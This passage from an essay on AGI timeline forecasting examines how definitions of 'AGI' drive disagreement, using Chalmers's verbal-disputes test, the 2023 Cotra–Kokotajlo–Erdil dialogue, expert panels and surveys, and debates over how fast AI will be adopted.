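The zero for memory storage depends on a rule requiring examiners to turn off external tools. Many AI products work around the lack of lasting memory by keeping notes or feeding a model a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions". They argue that long records are expensive, overload the model's attention and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

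That is a fair objection to treating a long record as memory, but it depends partly on the state of engineering, which changes. The best models now finish software tasks that take a person a work week, so the workarounds may achieve more than seemed likely in 2025. The line between real memory and a workaround is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A file of notes that the model keeps and consults would also be an added part, and it might pass some of the same tests. Hendrycks and colleagues even allow web search for questions about current affairs.

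Whether to let a model keep notes depends on what the score is for. Allowing notes makes sense if the score is meant to show what a model can do at work, since employees keep them, while banning them makes sense for a comparison with an unaided human mind. If notes had earned GPT-5 all ten points for memory storage, and GPT-4 none, GPT-5 would have scored 67% and the line through the two models' scores would reach 100% around August 2027.

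GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such a rule can matter, although they concern memory within a game rather than over days. ARC Prize recorded a score of 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort when the model could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.0% at the same setting when the software preserved its reasoning between moves.

### Scores for 2026

The line predicts a score of about 70% for September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, so scoring that model would be a simple way to test the prediction. But in August 2026, the score's official website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

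Google DeepMind has started on a different set of measurements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also draws on psychology and lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and reading and writing, the two domains in which GPT-5 got full marks, are not separate abilities on this list. The list includes social cognition, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give only two points out of 100 to working out what other people believe.

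DeepMind plans to give the same tasks to a representative sample of people and see where each AI falls among them, so the human level would be measured rather than assumed. A forecaster would still have to choose how many people an AI must beat, and at how many of the ten abilities, before it counts as AGI. Some of the tests don't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest in March, with $200,000 in prizes, to create them.

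## Forecasters who agree on the definition and still disagree on the date

Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about the future or only about what "AGI" means. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to tell which. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a term means.

His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. The people arguing agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so their dispute ends once they separate the two senses of "round".

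Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If the parties find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", he suggests replacing X with numbered terms. "AGI" would become AGI₁ and AGI₂, one for each side's definition, and each side would have to give a date for both.

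The result applies to a particular pair of people, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair and a factual dispute between another. Agreement can also be verbal, as when two people both say "AGI by 2030" but one means an automated programmer and the other means a robot that can do plumbing. Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers mentions contracts, and until April 2026 the meaning of "AGI" affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

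### Four, thirteen and forty years

Habryka's *AI Timelines* (November 2023) comes close to applying this test to AGI forecasts. It is a written conversation between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI). Habryka asked them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The question doesn't use the term AGI, and because it is about what AI will be able to do, slow adoption is no reason to give a late date. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063).

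Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the compute-based models developed from Cotra's biological anchors report, and they agreed about most of the mechanisms. Both expected companies to build the first such systems from language models plus a lot of tinkering. They disagreed mainly about how much tinkering and extra computing power this would take.

Cotra's biggest concern was transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in unfamiliar situations. Humans can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah. She expected AI programmers to be more like grizzly bears, which are superb at catching salmon because evolution prepared them for it. Such AI programmers might greatly speed up AI research, but gaps in their abilities would cause many small delays. She gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers within three or four years, the period when companies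 could still scale up quickly just by spending more, whereas Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

They also disagreed about unseen bottlenecks. Under Hofstadter's law, things always take longer than expected, even when one allows for the law. Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo had made too little allowance for this. He replied that the law applies to plans made of imagined steps, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to account for Hofstadter's. He could easily imagine the event happening in 2025, so he had doubled the wait to get 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but not fifteen.

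Erdil disagreed with Cotra mostly about how far to trust this kind of model. If he had been sure that compute-based models were right, he would have given roughly Cotra's answer. But he saw only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think such a model had captured most of what mattered. Cotra's forecast reaches 50% after 13 years, so at half weight it contributes only 25% by then. The rest of Erdil's probability depends on futures in which more computing power isn't enough and nobody has a concrete plan for what to do instead. He gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years.

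Erdil distrusted his own reasoning because he had once thought the evolution anchor was a solid upper limit on the computing required, then realised that it ignored a selection effect: people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve, however unlikely that was. The correction turned out to be negligible, but he hadn't known that in advance. This is a good argument for a wide range of dates, but not for 2063 in particular. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 and not 3 or 300, Erdil said he was giving the odds he would bet at, based on intuition.

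### The same evidence from different starting points

Kokotajlo then sketched a story in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026. For each stage of the story, each of the three estimated the probability they would give to "AGI by 2027" if they saw that stage come true.

| Latest stage observed | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model that can see and use a screen (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
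| A popular general-purpose agent (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model that plays some games well at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| An AI co-worker that doubles AI researchers' productivity (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| An AI that does basically all the research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

After four stages they would still have been far apart, at 90%, 75% and 30%, but they would have treated the evidence as about equally strong. Kokotajlo's odds would have risen from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9, Cotra's by a factor of 12, and Erdil's by a factor of about 7. So most of the remaining gap comes from their different starting probabilities.

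The fifth stage is different because it roughly doubles the odds for Kokotajlo and Cotra but multiplies Erdil's by more than 40. When the others asked why, he said he had imagined an AI doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, which he would already call AGI. If it could do only the research, he might hardly change his estimate, and the number would depend on what "AGI" meant. Habryka's question had avoided that word, but the story reintroduced it, so part of the disagreement was again about what the word meant.

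### How the disagreements have moved

Erdil has changed his forecast the most. In early 2025, in a comment on the dialogue, he cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30. By April it was about 20 (Erdil, 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*). He and Kokotajlo debated again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

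| | November 2023 | Early 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 (superintelligence) |
| Cotra | 2036 | Early 2030s | – |
| Erdil | 2063 | 2055 | 2040 (full automation) |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil has shrunk from 36 years to about 13, though the latest dates are for different events. Kokotajlo's row also omits an intermediate change: his median for AGI had slipped to 2030 before he moved it earlier again. Cotra's early-2025 date is an inference from her remark that her timelines had become similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt, who was about halfway between her old view and Kokotajlo's.

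In 2023, Erdil thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it did so in less than two. He also thought individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year within ten years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, so at least one of them was well past that figure. He shortened his forecast in 2025, partly because of revenue. He stopped short of a larger change because he thought agency and coherence over long tasks were still improving roughly as he had expected.

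The disagreement about transfer had the clearest test. In 2023 Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards Cotra's view if, by 2025, an AI trained on other kinds of video game could become decent at a first-person shooter within about an hour. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are partial evidence of this ability, since it learned small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year, though an AI could do that by training on each game at length, which would show little transfer. His median of 2040 for full automation is only four years later than the date Cotra gave in 2023 for remote jobs. But revenue was also one of his reasons for moving, so better transfer can't explain the whole change.

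Forecasters still disagree about what progress on benchmarks implies for AI's ability to do real jobs. By early 2025, AI was improving almost twice as fast as Cotra had expected at tasks that take a few hours, but she still got little use from it herself. She had expected AI to book her flights and restaurants before it could do hour-long programming tasks. She said that if it had done both, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo considered the lack of useful assistants weak evidence, because he had expected them to appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

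More recent evidence supports both sides. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on their organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task. That is fast progress, but a worker who met two-thirds of an employer's requirements would still need a lot of supervision.

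Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace of progress is to judge, even for someone who works at METR. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is well above her first guess, but at the current pace the horizon will reach only about 50 hours by the end of the year.

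Cotra also suggested that long projects may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because people routinely split year-long projects into smaller pieces, though they can hardly ever split a one-hour debugging task. If a year-long project is mostly a collection of tasks that take a week or two, teams of AIs that can do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that written tickets don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

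Cotra's view has changed most on automated research. In 2023 she thought Kokotajlo was too quick to assume that an AI resembling an OpenAI engineer would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold. In November 2026 she called METR's study of Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought it pointed towards much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Erdil has moved in the same direction. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu did not think an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, was plausible (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*). Erdil now gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%.

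Patel notes that neither of them considers 20% and 50% hugely different. Medians can make such a gap look larger than it is. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and another gives 45% and adds one percentage point for each later year. The first forecaster's median falls before 2029 and the second's at the end of 2033, although their probabilities for 2028 differ by only ten points. Small differences in probability produce large gaps between medians when people agree that AGI could come soon but think that, if it doesn't, it could take a very long time.

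The choice of definition also matters more as forecasts get shorter. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait. She defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The 25% is arbitrary, and a much earlier milestone would be when AI alone could make any progress. If the two milestones were two years apart, choosing the later one would double a two-year forecast but hardly change a 40-year one.

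Forecasters also disagree about how far apart such milestones are, which is a factual question. In the 2023 dialogue, both Cotra and Erdil disliked the term "AGI". Erdil expected AI to meet the various criteria for it at different times, passing casual Turing tests long before it could hold an ordinary job. Cotra expected AI to meet every plausible definition within a few years. Arguments about the definition can change the date by only those few years if Cotra is right, but could change it by decades if Erdil is.

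### The panel's AGI and TED-AI

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project never agreed on a common target, so Chalmers's numbered terms help compare them. Here, AGI₁ means AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, and AGI₂ means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| | AGI₁ (LEAP) | AGI₂ (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 90th-percentile professional | Top human experts |
| Breadth | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
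| Availability | On sale | Can exist only inside a company |
| Running cost | At most five times a person's | No limit |
| Settled by | A majority of panelists | No set procedure |
| Condition on the forecast | That the panel recognises it before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | Median of 2050 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

AGI₂ requires more skill than AGI₁, so a company that had AGI₂ would probably also have a system capable enough to be AGI₁. The company might then need several years to put that system on sale, make it cheap enough and convince the panel, but it is hard to see how this could take 22 years. If running costs fell by two-thirds each year, even a system that cost 45 times as much as a person would come within the panel's limit after two years.

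In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the experts' median answers imply about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI₁ by 2039. That is below the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for the chance of AGI₂ before 2028, so even a delay of more than eleven years between the two events would not be enough to reconcile the forecasts.

The no-slowdown condition could reconcile the forecasts, but only under strong assumptions. For a 35% chance without a slowdown to become a 20% chance overall, there must be a 43% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI₁ until after 2039. At 65%, the top of the range, the chance of such a slowdown must be 69%. Both slowdown figures are too low because they assume that AGI₁ never arrives between 2028 and 2039. A panelist could believe that a slowdown this long is this likely, but nothing in the institute's summary suggests that this is why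 its experts chose 2050.

Some of the gap comes from the six months between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecast. But Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was already 2030 in the spring, 20 years before the panel's date. The news seems to have shortened his forecast by about three years, to 2027. It might shorten the panelists' forecasts more, since they had assumed much slower progress than METR has since measured. Even if everything goes twice as fast as they expected, though, their date only moves from 2050 to 2038.

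Forecasters can also disagree about how much of the November change was a response to new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher and has read the same METR report, but he puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the group considers it likely. Neither the definition nor the evidence can explain that difference, which is much smaller than the one between the group and the panel.

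The group and the panel probably differ over the premise that Tadepalli disputed, which is that AI able to take over AI research will soon be able to do every other desk job too. This is an empirical question, so the disagreement would remain even if both sides stopped using the word "AGI".

### Supposing the acceleration has happened

Another way to locate a disagreement is to assume that one side is right about an early step and ask both sides what happens next. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025. The experts had experience in either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress.

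The survey defined a threefold acceleration without using the word AGI. Effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

The participants then supposed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. The two groups therefore nearly agreed on what such an AI would lead to, and most of their original disagreement seems to have been about whether AI would get that far. Supposing that AI had beaten people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

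The experts and superforecasters agreed on the acceleration but not on its effects. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year and an increase in disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap, since tripling 0.5%, for example, gives only 1.5%.

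Here too, the forecasters brought AGI into their written explanations. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would bring AGI, while the superforecasters were split. This difference could explain only a small part of the gap. Suppose a superforecaster gives such an event a 1% chance after the acceleration and thinks the acceleration has an even chance of bringing AGI. Their chance of the event given AGI can't be more than 2%, because half of 2% is already 1%. The superforecasters also had reasons unrelated to the meaning of AGI. They thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent extreme changes.

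The medians are fragile because there were few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The question about acceleration will at least get an answer fairly soon. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027, so progress would have to average three times its old pace over the next two years. METR's latest estimate for one company, Anthropic, is about twice the old pace.

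### Normal technology and the speed of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, while *AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. These views seem to contradict each other, but "normal" is as open to verbal disputes as "AGI" is. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework on the condition that there is no discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. *AI 2027* forecasts such a discontinuity. The two sides could agree about what would happen without one and disagree only about how likely it is.

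Narayanan also argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This doesn't contradict a forecast of TED-AI in 2027 either, because TED-AI only has to be able to do white-collar work. The factual disagreement is over how long TED-AI would take to spread, and whether slow adoption would slow its development.

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, a view he discussed with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in 2025. Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent can't fix its failures until they occur in real use. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

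Cotra relayed a similar argument from several sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil at the time. They argued that AI is too unreliable and risky for people to use it much, so its effects on the world will come late. Cotra found this more convincing than before because it matched her own experience. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected early systems to be reliable. He thought AI companies would use them anyway to automate their own research, and that the much better systems this produced would be reliable.

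His answer is most convincing for programming inside AI companies, where the users are experts, mistakes are fairly easy to find, and nobody has to persuade a customer. The rapid spread of coding agents there supports him. His answer is less convincing for jobs in which AI has to learn from failures outside the company. If Narayanan is right about those jobs, a company could automate AI research in 2027 and still need years of trials before its systems could replace nurse managers or insurance adjusters, however fast its researchers worked.

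The evidence on adoption suggests delays of years more often than decades. Cotra recalled that the AI products of 2023 were about as good as she had expected products to be by 2021. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. These are impressions from people who mostly expect AI to have very large effects. But a lag of that size is too short to move a forecast from 2027 to 2050, unless the forecaster also expects slow adoption to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

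### Colleagues with the same data

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause only some of the disagreement over timelines. They observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the rest to three questions: whether current methods can produce the missing abilities, how fast AI will spread, and how fast it will improve once it helps with its own development.

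Matthew Barnett and Erdil were colleagues at Epoch AI, which collects much of the data other forecasters use, but in a conversation it published in March 2025, Barnett described the two of them as roughly the poles of opinion there. In August, members of the AI Futures Project used the same model and the same milestone, and their median dates for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

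The RAND conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't include an estimate of either share. The three participants in the 2023 dialogue disagreed by 36 years about a single, carefully worded event, but Habryka invited them because they disagreed so much. Forecasters chosen at random would probably be closer together on the same question, so the 36-year gap is a poor basis for an estimate.
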